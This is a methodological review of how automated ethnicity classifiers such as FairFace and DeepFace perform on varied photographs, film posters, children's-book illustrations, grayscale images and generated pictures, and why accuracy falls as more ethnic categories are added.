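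*Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (Liu and Guo, 2018) measured consistency across photographs of the same person, but for facial traits other than ethnicity. The study used a program to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about the face in each of 9,376 photographs of 293 people, about 32 per person. A question scores 0 when all of a person's photographs get the same answer and 100 when the answers split evenly. "Male" scored 0.2. "High cheekbones" scored 48, so the more common answer covered only about 76% of a person's photographs on average, although cheekbones don't change between pictures. Low scores are harder to interpret. "Pointy nose" also scored 0.2, but a program that almost never answers yes would score just as low.

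Liu and Guo did not test ethnicity, but their result is relevant because an ethnicity classifier might use bone structure. They also found inconsistencies in the human labels of CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity pictures, so some of the instability exists before training begins.

Computer-generated faces now allow much tighter control over what differs between pictures. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) varied pose, lighting, expression and age on synthetic faces to test face recognition, and annotators confirmed that the changes looked as intended. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) used 18,000 synthetic pictures, 30 variations of each of 600 faces, to study how a model that handles pictures and text judges people. Both studies had other aims, but the same pictures could be run through FairFace or DeepFace to easily count how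 many labels change with pose alone.

### Measuring consistency across ordinary photographs

The best evidence on ethnicity classifiers themselves comes from uncontrolled photographs. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues show mathematically that errors in ethnicity labels bias audits of other AI systems. Their test of classifiers assumes that an ideal one gives every picture of a person the same label. It requires knowing only which pictures show the same person, so it works with any category scheme and doesn't require deciding which ethnicity is correct.

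For each person, they calculate the share of photographs that received each label. They then compute the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how mixed a set is, and divide it by its largest possible value:

inconsistency = −(sum of share × ln(share) over the labels used) ÷ ln(number of groups)

Suppose a four-group classifier labels three photographs of a woman "Indian" and a fourth "White". The label shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.56. Dividing by ln 4 (1.39), the maximum entropy for four groups, gives her a score of 0.41. Four identical labels would score 0, a two-two split 0.5, and four different labels 1. The final score is the average across everyone in the dataset.

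One study measured accuracy on BFW, RFW and BUPT, three datasets that use the groups Asian, Black, Indian and White. It used 63,000 pictures of 1,400 people from BUPT, a large collection of celebrity photographs. It measured consistency on BFW and BUPT, which have many pictures of each person.

Besides testing FairFace and DeepFace, Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues built their own classifiers. They froze networks trained to recognize individual people and trained only a small final classifier on top, using 100,000 BUPT pictures of about 25,000 other people. One version of the final classifier draws straight boundaries between the groups in embedding space, and another can draw curved ones.

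| Classifier | Accuracy, BFW | Accuracy, RFW | Accuracy, BUPT | Inconsistency, BFW | Inconsistency, BUPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 87.9% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| DeepFace | 82.3% | 82.3% | 74.4% | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| FairFace's design, retrained on its public pictures | 64.0% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FairFace's design, retrained on BUPT pictures | 78.2% | 77.8% | 89.4% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
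| Frozen recognition network, straight boundaries | 90.6% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Frozen recognition network, curved boundaries | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Same, with recognition training on 40 million pictures | 95.6% | 95.0% | 92.4% | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The inconsistency scores are easier to understand as numbers of photographs. BFW has 25 pictures per person, and a person scores 0.12 if one picture has an odd label, 0.20 if two do and 0.32 if four do. FairFace's average of 0.19 is therefore what it would get if about two of every person's 25 pictures had a label different from the rest. DeepFace's 0.29 corresponds to between three and four. The averages do not show how the odd labels are spread across people, and a minority of people with very mixed labels could produce the same scores.

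The frozen network with curved boundaries scored 0.08, which is less than one odd label per person. It was right about 95% of the time on BFW and RFW, where its error rate was less than half of FairFace's. Its accuracy also varied less across the four groups, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on BFW compared with 3.5 for FairFace. Much of FairFace's instability therefore comes from how its developers trained it, and better training removes that part without better photographs.

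Network size explains only part of the gain, since a frozen ResNet-34, the same design as FairFace's, reached 92% on BFW. A more likely reason is that a network trained to recognize people already produces similar embeddings for one person in different light and poses. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the version with straight boundaries used the same kind of network and was no more consistent than FairFace on BFW.

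Varied faces in the training data also helped. A classifier trained on 20,000 pictures reached 89.6% on RFW when they showed 500 people 40 times each, and 92.0% when they showed 20,000 people once each. Khan and Fu had reached a similar conclusion by comparing whole datasets.

The comparison somewhat favors the new classifiers on BUPT, because they learned from labels in the same collection. After retraining on BUPT, FairFace's design scored 89% there but 78% on the other two datasets, which shows how large that advantage can be. The new classifiers, however, were slightly more accurate on BFW and RFW than on BUPT. Their 95% accuracy applies only to four broad groups, with no Latino or Middle Eastern category, and the reference labels do not record what the people pictured call themselves.

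A classifier that labelled everybody White would score 0 for inconsistency but mislabel everyone who was not White. Accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. The last row of the table has almost the same accuracy as the row above it but about twice the inconsistency. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues suspect this is because the 40 million pictures were heavily unbalanced between groups, whereas the smaller set was balanced.

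They also applied their measure to a scheme that sorts faces into four segments by measured skin color instead of into ethnic groups. This scheme was less consistent than FairFace and DeepFace, and its scores varied widely between segments. Doh and colleagues suggest measuring traits such as skin tone instead of race, but in ordinary photographs an automatic skin color label may change from picture to picture even more often than an ethnicity label does.

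## What goes wrong with posters, illustrations and altered colours?

Poster designers and illustrators deliberately change faces, and the result can be unlike anything in a classifier's training data. A difference between the images a model was trained on and the images people later give it is called a domain shift. Even moving between two collections of photographs is a domain shift, and it lowered the average accuracy of all four of Khan and Fu's classifiers. FairFace and DeepFace were also trained on photographs, so posters and picture books are a much larger shift for them.

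### What designers and illustrators change

A patch of skin in a photograph might have red, green and blue values of 200, 140 and 110. If a designer who wants a cold, night-time mood cuts the red to 40% and the green to 70% of their original values and raises the blue by 20%, the patch becomes a dull blue with values of 80, 98 and 132. Tinted room light also multiplies each channel, and Krishnapriya and colleagues could reverse this because every face was photographed against a gray background of known value. A poster has no such background. If the designer has made one cheek blue and the other orange, no single correction will restore the face.

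Posters are also hard to classify because of their layout. Designers cut actors out of separate photographs, tilt and shrink them, and paste them together, so a poster may show one large, clear face and several tiny ones in half profile.

Drawings differ even more from photographs. An illustrator can reduce an eye to a dot and a nose to a line, which removes most of the detail that a network learned to use. *The effect of animated Sci-Fi characters' racial presentation on narrative engagement* compares animated faces to caricatures, with stylized versions of the features that viewers associate with a race. Viewers still sort these characters by race, often without meaning to. They can do so because they know cartoon conventions, which vary between illustrators and which a network does not learn from photographs.

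Hendrickx and colleagues give novelty and ambiguity as two reasons for a model to abstain. Both can apply to one drawing, because it is unlike the photographs the model learned from and the artist may have given no clear sign of the character's race.

### Identifying the actor instead of classifying the poster

Kagan and colleagues wanted to measure ethnicity on film posters but decided not to classify the faces on them, because the unnatural backgrounds, mixed colors and unclear angles often led to poor classifications. They illustrate the problem with two pictures of Jennifer Aniston, one a plain portrait and the other recolored in the style of a poster for *Blade Runner 2049*. They give no accuracy for classifying poster faces directly, so it is unclear how much their alternative gained. It worked like this:

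1. They collected 286,654 posters for non-animated films that at least 1,000 people had rated on IMDb, an online film database. Removing near-duplicates, such as the same artwork with its title in another language, left 125,439.
2. A face detector called RetinaFace located the faces on these posters.
3. They downloaded up to three profile photographs of each cast member and discarded the grayscale ones.
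4. ArcFace, a face recognition network, turned each poster face and each profile photograph into an embedding. The software then looked for the closest match to each poster face among the film's cast.
5. FairFace classified the matched actor's profile photographs, never the poster face.

The cast list makes step 4 easier by ruling out almost everyone. A distorted embedding of Aniston's face only has to be closer to her own photographs than to those of her co-stars. Kagan and colleagues expected that using only the ten top-billed actors would work better, but this matched 69% of the detected faces, against 71% for the whole cast. IMDb's cast order was arbitrary for some films, so the top ten sometimes left out the stars.

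To check the matches, they compared 149 faces from 50 randomly chosen posters with the matched actors' headshots by eye. All 149 matches were correct, so the true error rate for matched faces is probably below about 2%. The check does not cover the roughly 30% of faces that the software left unmatched, because there was no headshot to compare them with.

Unmatched faces drop out of the statistics. Some may belong to people who are not on the cast list. Others are probably too small, too heavily recolored or turned too far away, the same problems that led Kagan and colleagues to avoid classifying posters. If 80% of the matched faces are White but only 65% of the unmatched ones are, the true share on the posters is about 76%, and checking the matched faces would not reveal the difference.

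The grayscale filter measured how far each pixel's red, green and blue values were from their average, a distance of zero in a gray pixel. It cut the collection from 217,575 photographs to 179,858 and left 16,263 of the 118,136 actors (14%) with none. Black-and-white portraits are more common for actors of earlier decades, so the loss probably affects the early part of a sixty-year trend most. Kagan and colleagues also report trouble predicting race in older black-and-white films, which had few non-White faces.

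Their method also changes what the study measures, because it records how an actor looks in a publicity photograph. That suits a question about which actors studios put on posters, but it is less suitable for a question about what passers-by see, since a White actor whom the poster presents as an Egyptian prince still counts as White. The method also requires a cast of real people, so it cannot work for cartoon characters. It leaves FairFace's errors on ordinary photographs in place, and in the study's own check these were far more common with seven groups than with four.

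The study appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2024, and descriptions of the two versions give different sample sizes. The journal abstract by Kagan and colleagues still mentions nearly 125,000 posters. *White actors featured more than non-white actors on American film posters*, a press summary of the journal version, gives over 45,000 posters for over 24,000 English-language films made in the United States between 1960 and 2021. The larger figure is the number of posters collected, and the smaller is probably the sample behind the published results on American films. The number of films is harder to explain, because the preprint's count of 24,062 films with a face on at least one poster included foreign films, so a set restricted to American ones should be smaller.

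### Missed faces and mislabelled faces

Picture books have no cast list, so a study of them has to find and classify the drawn faces. Either step can go wrong, and missed faces can skew the results even if every detected face is classified correctly. Suppose a set of books shows 80 White and 20 Black characters, and the detector finds 90% of the White faces and 70% of the Black ones. The classifier receives 72 White and 14 Black faces, so the Black share comes out at 16% instead of 20%. Reviewers can spot mislabelled faces in the data, but they have to go back to the original pages to notice missed ones.

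Missed faces shrink the sample, and they also skew each group's share if the detector misses some groups more often than others. Microsoft's detector did this even on photographs, so it isn't safe to assume equal miss rates on posters and illustrations.

Szasz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books*, examined both steps using a collection of 1,130 award-winning books published between 1923 and 2019. More than 80% of the pictures in children's books are illustrations. To train a detector, they drew boxes around 5,403 faces on 1,963 scanned pages. They included some animals with human-like faces so that the model would not depend on human features and skin colours, and left out faces that were hard for a reader to make out.

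They compared this detector with one they trained on iCartoon, a public set of cartoon faces, and with Google Vision, a commercial service. The counts below come from books that won or were honored by the Newbery and Caldecott awards, two American prizes for children's books. Precision and recall come from separate test illustrations.

| Detector | Faces found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
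| Trained on faces from children's books | 22,198 | 93.4% | 76.8% |
| Trained on iCartoon | 17,657 | 87.8% | 78.4% |
| Google Vision | 2,957 | not reported | not reported |

Szasz and colleagues suggest that Google Vision found so few faces because it was trained on photographs. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gap. The abstract reports 2.5 times as many faces as Google Vision on the test data, the main text gives 5.5 times, and the counts in the table work out to 7.5 times.

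If the precision and recall in the first row also hold for the prize-winning books, about 20,700 of the 22,198 boxes contain a face, and the books contain about 27,000 faces. Google Vision would then have found at most 11% of them. Statistics based on its output would describe photographs and the small minority of drawn faces that look like photographs.

The better detector still missed nearly a quarter of the faces. It also drew roughly 1,500 boxes around things that are not faces, and a classifier without a "none of these" option assigns a race to each box. Detectors do no better on some other kinds of art. Szasz and colleagues cite one that found 75% of the faces in a set of artworks and another, built for comics, that found only half.

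### A classifier trained on drawings

For the second step, three research assistants each labelled the race, gender and age of 980 faces from the books, 78% of them drawn. Each face received its most common label. Unlike most datasets, this one let raters answer "unsure", which became the race label for 161 faces (16%).

Szasz and colleagues trained one classifier on 700 of these faces and another on UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 photographs, using the same Google software for both. They compared these with a FairFace classifier, whose seven groups they merged into four: Asian, Black, White, and Latinx and others. The table shows how often each classifier matched the raters on the remaining 280 faces. The last row shows agreement among the raters, measured with Fleiss' kappa.

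| | Race | Gender | Age (five groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on faces from children's books | 54.3% | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Trained on UTKFace photographs | 44.4% | 65.2% | 29.4% |
| FairFace | 40.5% | 66.8% | 56.5% |
| Agreement between raters (kappa) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The paper's main result is that the new classifier is 34% more accurate than FairFace on race. This is a relative gain, from 40.5% for FairFace to 54.3% for the new classifier, or about 14 percentage points. The new classifier still disagreed with the raters on almost half the faces.

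FairFace's 40.5% is about what a program would score by calling every face White, since 377 of the 980 faces, or 38%, had that label. Leaving out the faces marked "unsure" would raise that program's score to 46%, above both classifiers trained on photographs. On drawn faces, the two classifiers may add almost no information about race beyond White being the most common label.

With 280 test faces, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, so the 4-point gap between the UTKFace classifier and FairFace means little, but the 14-point gap between FairFace and the new classifier is probably real. Training on drawings may not explain all of that gain, because the new classifier also learned from the same three raters whose labels served as the test. It could have picked up their particular habits, including when they would answer "unsure".

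Training on drawings did not help with gender, on which the new classifier scored about 13 points below FairFace, although the raters agreed more about gender than about race. Szasz and colleagues attribute their classifier's low scores to its small, unbalanced training set. More labelled drawings would probably help, but only up to a point on race, where the raters' kappa was 0.60, because a classifier cannot reliably match labels on which people disagree.

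The drop from photographs to drawings is clearest for the UTKFace classifier. On photographs outside its training set, its precision was 91% and its recall 89%. On faces from the books, it matched the raters' race labels 44% of the time. These are different measures, and the raters were less certain than UTKFace's labels imply, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap.

In *What We Teach About Race and Gender*, a larger study of the same books, the same team, Adukia, Eble and colleagues, used a classifier trained on UTKFace. They argue that its errors would be consistent across collections of books, so comparisons between collections remain valid. That holds only if the collections are illustrated in similar ways, and the team's own results suggest that their use of color differs. Books that won awards for highlighting people of color or women show darker skin over time, while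 mainstream books, according to the study, have "consistently depicted chromatically ambiguous characters". A classifier that has trouble with ambiguous skin would make more errors on the mainstream books.

Adukia and colleagues used skin color as a second measure partly because they found that human raters' own identities systematically affected which race they assigned to drawn characters. Replacing the classifier with human raters therefore does not remove the bias, and using raters from a single background can hide it.

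### Blue, green and uncolored skin

Characters in picture books can be blue, green or the plain white of the page. Adukia and colleagues did not try to convert these colors into human ones. They sorted each face into one of three types, based on the average red (R), green (G) and blue (B) values of its main skin colors:

- A face is monochromatic if R, G and B are nearly equal, meaning that their standard deviation is no higher than a set threshold. This type includes grayscale and sepia pictures.
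- A face that is not monochromatic has a human skin color if R ≥ G ≥ B, which covers browns and beiges.
- Every other face has a non-typical color, such as blue or green.

A face with red, green and blue values of 150, 100 and 70 counts as human, one with 120, 118 and 121 as monochromatic, and one with 60, 160 and 90 as non-typical. To set the threshold for separating monochromatic from coloured faces, the researchers labelled 2,836 faces by hand and tried every whole number from 0 to 100. The best threshold was 82.9% accurate. The rule for telling human from non-typical colours was 82.1% accurate on the same faces.

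The team then analyzed the three types separately, so that a blue monster would not affect the average skin tone of the human characters. But the rule uses only color. The recolored face from the start of this section, at 80, 98 and 132, would count as non-typical although it belongs to a real person. A bright yellow creature would count as human, because Adukia and colleagues widened the range to include the pure white and yellow that illustrators use for people.

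Separating the types also does not show the race of a gray face. The study's appendix plots the skin tones of monochromatic faces by predicted race, so the race classifier labelled these faces too, without any color information.

The team measured lightness with L*, which works without color. The Individual Typology Angle does not work on gray pictures because its formula divides by b*, the yellowness of the skin, which is zero when there is no color. Every gray face with an L* above 50 gets 90°, which means very light skin, and every one below 50 gets −90°, which means dark skin. Two almost identical faces with L* values of 49 and 51 are therefore placed at opposite ends of the scale.

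The software that separates skin from eyes, hair and background gave a usable result for only 81% of the more than 54,000 faces the detector found. The detector found about 77% of the faces in the test illustrations, so only about 62 of every 100 drawn faces would reach the skin color results.

### Faces in black and white

Kagan and colleagues discarded grayscale photographs because they considered ethnicity harder to identify in them. Networks can do some tasks, such as face recognition, without color. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) compared the similarity scores that a network trained on color photographs gave to the same pairs of pictures in color and in grayscale. The scores were essentially the same, and grayscale put no demographic group at a particular disadvantage.

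This helps explain why matching poster faces to actors can work, though a poster's uneven blue and orange tint differs from an even gray. It does not show that ethnicity classification still works without color. A recognition network learns to match photographs of one person under different lights, so it gains little from relying on color. An ethnicity classifier can gain more from color, because skin color helps separate some groups. A classifier built on a recognition network, like the best one from Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues, may lose less accuracy on gray pictures than FairFace or DeepFace would.

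There is little research on this. Bhatta (2024), in *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia*, knew of only one earlier study of how color affects face recognition networks. People rely on color to some extent. Bhatta cites an experiment in which they were worse at detecting faces shown without color, even when the rest of the scene kept its color.

The only evidence on how ethnicity classifiers handle grayscale generated faces is a remark in Yamani and Baslyman (2024). They used DeepFace to label pictures of workers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, then checked the labels by hand. They report that DeepFace had "issues" with the race of grayscale pictures but give no error rate. Their check may also understate the problem, because the reviewer corrected DeepFace's labels instead of labelling the pictures from scratch. They acknowledge that this pulls the human labels toward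 the model's.

Yamani and Baslyman do give figures for pictures that should not have received a label. In a set of 570, the reviewer assigned no race to 38 because they showed no face or were of poor quality. DeepFace labelled 18 of these 38 White and divided the rest almost evenly among its other five groups. Those 18 labels add about 3 percentage points to the White share of the whole set.

Human annotators don't have to guess in such cases if the instructions give them another option. In *A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of generated pictures, annotators could label skin colour as darker, lighter or in-between, or indicate that no skin colour information was available.

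### When a generator changes the style by itself

Image generators often produce pictures in an artistic style that the prompt didn't request. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, gave three generators prompts of the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]", such as a person listening to music in the 17th century. They sorted the 30,000 resulting pictures by style with a model that was 89% accurate on its validation pictures. The table shows each generator's most common style for some periods.

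| Period in the prompt | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | 88% painting | 86% painting | 93% engraving |
| 19th century | 58% painting | 64% painting | 61% engraving |
| 1910s | 75% monochrome photograph | 82% monochrome photograph | 73% monochrome photograph |
| 1930s | 77% monochrome photograph | 79% monochrome photograph | 73% monochrome photograph |
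| 21st century | 84% color photograph | 94% color photograph | 83% illustration |

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić then used FairFace to count the people of each race in the same pictures. The style changes with the period, so FairFace's errors probably do too. If it mislabels engravings more often than photographs, the change of style could explain part of any apparent change in the racial mix between the 17th and 21st centuries.

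Asking for a different style did not reliably help. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić told Stable Diffusion XL to produce photorealistic pictures and avoid monochrome, 83% of its pictures of the 17th century were still engravings. Its pictures of the 1910s changed, but mostly into paintings.

The style of the pictures also limits what a validation test can show. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) tested a race classifier on 10,000 pictures per group from Stable Diffusion XL and concluded that it was well suited to that generator's output. The test prompts specified a photo, a close-up headshot facing forward and sharp focus. In De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić's study, the same generator produced mostly illustrations from simple prompts about the present day, and classifying illustrations is a different task.

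Recent vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text, do well on photographs of faces. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained small classifiers on the embeddings from several of them, and the best reached 95.84% accuracy on four ethnic groups, with different people in the training and test sets. These models were also trained on far more varied pictures than FairFace was, so they may cope better with drawings and posters, but accuracy on face photographs doesn't show whether they do.

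Such models can also follow an instruction to abstain. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* instructed its three models to name a race only when the visual cues were clear. A similar instruction would avoid forcing a label on a paper-white cartoon face, but it would also remove that face from the count. If illustrators draw characters of some groups more ambiguously than others, the remaining faces would misrepresent the mix of characters in the book.

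## Why does precision fall as categories are added?

Ethnicity classifiers also make mistakes on plain color portraits, and the number of mistakes depends heavily on how many groups they can choose from. In their film-poster study, Kagan and colleagues ran FairFace on actors' profile photographs because the recolored faces on the posters were too hard to classify. They first tested FairFace's two models on a small sample of actors. Average precision was 92.85% for the four-group model and 61.37% for the seven-group model.

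### Ten actors per group

For each group on a model's list, Kagan and colleagues chose five actors and five actresses at random and looked up their ethnic origin on IMDb, for a total of 40 people for the four-group model and 70 for the seven-group model. They published only percentages, but the counts can be calculated because each group had ten people. Multiplying a group's recall by ten gives the number of its members labelled correctly, and dividing that by precision gives the total number of people who received the label. In the four-group test, all ten White actors were labelled correctly and precision was 71.42%, so 10 ÷ 0.7142 = 14 people were labelled White.

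| Four-group model | Correct, of 10 | Actors given this label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Black | 9 | 9 | 100% | 90% |
| Indian | 7 | 7 | 100% | 70% |
| White | 10 | 14 | 71% | 100% |
| All | 36 of 40 | 40 | 92.85% (average) | 90% (average) |

| Seven-group model | Correct, of 10 | Actors given this label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
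| Black | 7 | 7 | 100% | 70% |
| East Asian | 9 | 15 | 60% | 90% |
| Southeast Asian | 2 | 3 | 67% | 20% |
| White | 10 | 18 | 56% | 100% |
| Indian | 4 | 6 | 67% | 40% |
| Latino | 4 | 13 | 31% | 40% |
| Middle Eastern | 4 | 8 | 50% | 40% |
| All | 40 of 70 | 70 | 61.37% (average) | 57% (average) |

All four of the four-group model's mistakes were "White" labels, one given to a Black actor and three to Indian actors. Its precision for "White" was therefore 10 out of 14, while its other three labels were always correct.

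The seven-group model correctly labelled 40 of 70 actors. In its 30 mistakes, it used the label "Latino" nine times, "White" eight times and "East Asian" six times. Only 4 of the 13 actors it labelled Latino were Latino.

Some drop is inevitable, because random guessing scores 25% with four equal groups and 14% with seven. But kappa, which corrects for chance, also falls, from 0.87 to 0.50, so chance alone does not explain the drop.

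With so few actors, the figures for single groups are very uncertain. The perfect score for White actors, ten out of ten, is compatible with a true rate near 72%, because a model with that rate would still get all ten right about 4% of the time. The 67% precision for Southeast Asian is based on three labels, and changing one of them could move the seven-group average by nearly five points. The gap in overall accuracy is more reliable, with a 95% range of roughly 77% to 96% for four groups and 45% to 68% for seven.

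The four-group test was also easier than labelling the film casts because it included no Latino or Middle Eastern actors. The casts did include them, and the model had to give them a label. If the test had included ten of each and the model had labelled them all White, White precision would have been 10 out of 34, or 29%. Whether "White" is wrong for a Middle Eastern actor depends on the category scheme. Kärkkäinen and Joo list several older face datasets, such as LFWA+, that put Middle Eastern people in the White group.

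The reference labels may account for some of the errors on Latino actors. Kagan and colleagues checked each actor's origin, whereas FairFace learned from observers' judgments of appearance. Feliciano's observers often put Latino daters in another group, so a model that perfectly imitated human observers would probably still have misclassified some of the ten Latino actors.

### The same pictures with six groups and seven

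The two models classified different sets of actors, so the poster study cannot show how much of the drop comes from the categories alone. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) provides a cleaner test because it scored the same 10,954 FairFace test pictures twice, first with East Asian and Southeast Asian combined into one group and then with all seven groups. It compared FairFace's own classifier with models that process both pictures and text: OpenAI's GPT-4o and CLIP, and a version of Google's PaliGemma that the researchers trained further on FairFace pictures.

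| Classifier | Accuracy, six groups | Accuracy, seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace's classifier | 77.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| CLIP | 70.7% | 64.2% |
| PaliGemma, trained on FairFace | 81.1% | 75.7% |

Splitting one group lowered the accuracy of each of these classifiers by 5 to 8 points. Average precision also fell, from 75% to 69% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 75% for the retrained PaliGemma.

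Merging two labels in a classifier's output cannot lower its accuracy, because correct labels stay correct and mix-ups between the two groups become correct. If the retrained PaliGemma's six-group score came from merging its labels in this way, the 5.4-point gain means that it had confused East and Southeast Asian on about 590 pictures, a fifth of all the Asian faces in the test.

Kärkkäinen and Joo found the same confusion in photographs from outside their dataset, taken from Twitter users, news outlets and pictures of protests. FairFace's classifier recognized 76.4% of East Asian faces and 37.6% of Southeast Asian ones. When they merged the two groups, it recognized 88.3%. The merged figure would have fallen between the other two if the classifier had never confused the groups with each other, so many of the missed faces must have received the other group's label.

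The "Latino" label was also the least reliable in the large test. The retrained PaliGemma's precision was 89% for Black, 79% for White, 78% for Indian, 76% for East Asian, 75% for Middle Eastern, 68% for Southeast Asian and 63% for Latino. The test contained 1,623 Latino faces, so the poor Latino result in the poster study was not just due to chance in a sample of ten actors.

### More rivals for every face

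A classifier labels a face correctly only if it scores the right group higher than every other group. With four groups, there are six pairs it can confuse, and with seven there are 21.

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, worked out how accuracy should change as a list grows. For any one picture, let u be the chance that the correct label outscores a rival drawn at random. With k labels on the list there are k − 1 rivals, and the result is:

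expected accuracy = the average of u^(k − 1) over all pictures

A clear face with a u of 0.99 gets the right label 97% of the time against three rival categories and 94% of the time against six. For an ambiguous face with a u of 0.80, the chance falls from 51% to 26%. Adding categories therefore lowers accuracy slightly for people who look typical of their group and much more for people who look less typical.

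The formula assumes that the labels are drawn at random from a large pool and that the classifier learns to score each one separately. Neither is true of ethnicity classifiers, because people choose the groups deliberately and a neural network learns all the scores together. The formula is still a useful benchmark. If accuracy is 90% against three other groups, the formula predicts at least 81% against six, because the average of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its average. The seven-group model in the poster study scored 57%. The samples were small and the actors differed, but a shortfall this large suggests that the added groups were unusually hard to distinguish from the others. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) makes the same general point, that the loss of accuracy depends on the classifier and on how the classes interact.

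Precision also falls for a reason unrelated to appearance. When one group is split in two, each new group has a smaller base rate, so at the same error rates a larger share of its labels are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 faces are Asian, and a classifier recognizes 90% of them and wrongly labels 2.5% of everyone else as Asian. It labels 180 Asian faces and 20 others as Asian, a precision of 90%. If the same 200 faces are split into 100 East Asian and 100 Southeast Asian faces and both rates stay the same, the classifier applies "East Asian" to 90 correct faces and about 22 of the other 900, so precision drops to 80%. The loss is greater when some groups are rare.

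### Labellers disagree about the same groups

People also find the added groups harder to label, which limits how well any classifier can score. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* had two people label 648 pictures using seven groups similar to FairFace's. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.654. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East or Southeast Asian. Disagreement was also higher between Black and Latino, and between Middle Eastern and South Asian.

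The study's own classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.638. Its accuracy on the study's test pictures was 87.4%, compared with 72% for FairFace's classifier on its own seven-group test. Much of that difference arises because the study's test set contained only pictures on which three AI models had agreed, which excluded many of the faces that people disagree about.

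Using very few groups reduces the disagreement but does not end it. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) examined whether image generators reproduce the racial mix of their training pictures. To make the labels less ambiguous, they condensed FairFace's seven groups into three: Black, white, and neither. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which had also supplied FairFace's labels, to sort 1,000 FairFace pictures into these groups or answer "cannot determine". The workers' answers matched the FairFace labels 76% of the time. Some mismatches may be "cannot determine" answers, which had no equivalent in FairFace's original labelling. People confused Black and white faces with each other least, and Maluleke and colleagues limited their main comparison to those two groups.

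When groups overlap, the choice of classifier can determine which group's members are mislabelled as the other's. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* tested two versions of the model LaViDa, which share a training pipeline but are built on different language models. One labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces as East Asian. On a set with equal numbers from each group, its precision for the East Asian label would be at most about 40%, even if it recognized every East Asian face. The other version leaned toward Indian and White labels instead. On the same pictures, a study would find a surplus of East Asian people with the first version but not with the second.

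### Merging groups into "Others"

Researchers often respond to this confusion by merging the groups that cause it. Wei and colleagues used FairFace to study pictures from eight image generators, starting with five groups: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. They tested the classifier on 739 studio photographs from the Chicago Face Database, and it did much worse on Indian and Latino faces than on the rest. They then merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one group called "Others" and scored the results again. They did the same with DeepFace, and with 40,000 generated pictures whose prompts named a race.

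| Classifier and pictures | Accuracy, five groups | Accuracy, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 739 photographs | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| DeepFace, 739 photographs | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| FairFace, 40,000 generated pictures | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| DeepFace, 40,000 generated pictures | 75.8% | 80.2% |

On the photographs, merging categories turned about 25 of FairFace's mistakes and about 72 of DeepFace's into correct answers. Wei and colleagues report the 90% in their main text as FairFace's accuracy for race, so a reader who wants to count Latino faces would overestimate how well FairFace identifies them.

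Nineteen people labelled generated faces to test whether the classifier was to blame. Each person saw 50 faces for each of six groups and gave a first impression by choosing one of the groups or "other". An answer was correct if it matched the race named in the prompt. The raters correctly labelled about 96% of Asian faces, 97% of Black faces and 89% of White faces. They labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and they labelled Latino faces "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" almost equally often.

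Wei and colleagues then measured how well the groups in FairFace separate in embedding space. They divided the distance between the centers of two groups by how widely the faces in those groups spread around them, so a higher score means better separation. White, Black and Asian faces scored between 5.96 and 7.02 against one another. Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces scored between 0.11 and 0.48, which means that they overlapped almost completely.

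Wei and colleagues conclude that even a very good classifier could not reliably tell these three groups apart from pictures alone. The evidence supports this for generated faces but is weaker for photographs. Two of the generators drew Indian faces that closely resembled Latino ones, so the raters may have been looking at pictures that did not match the prompt. The raters spent about three seconds on each face, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts, who may share the same habits of classification. The embedding result comes from FairFace itself, so it mainly explains why FairFace confuses the groups.

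Results on real photographs are more encouraging for two of the three groups. The retrained PaliGemma's precision was 78% for Indian and 75% for Middle Eastern faces, close to its 79% for White faces. The same annotators labeled its training and test images, which inflates all three figures. Still, a model could not have reached them if the groups looked the same in photographs. Precision for Latino faces was lower, at 63%.

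Merging categories also removes only the errors between the merged groups. In the poster study's seven-group test, 8 of the 18 actors labelled White were not White. Merging the other six groups into a single "non-White" group would raise accuracy from 57% to 89% (62 of 70 actors), but precision for White would still be 10 out of 18. The higher accuracy would therefore not improve an estimate of the share of White actors.

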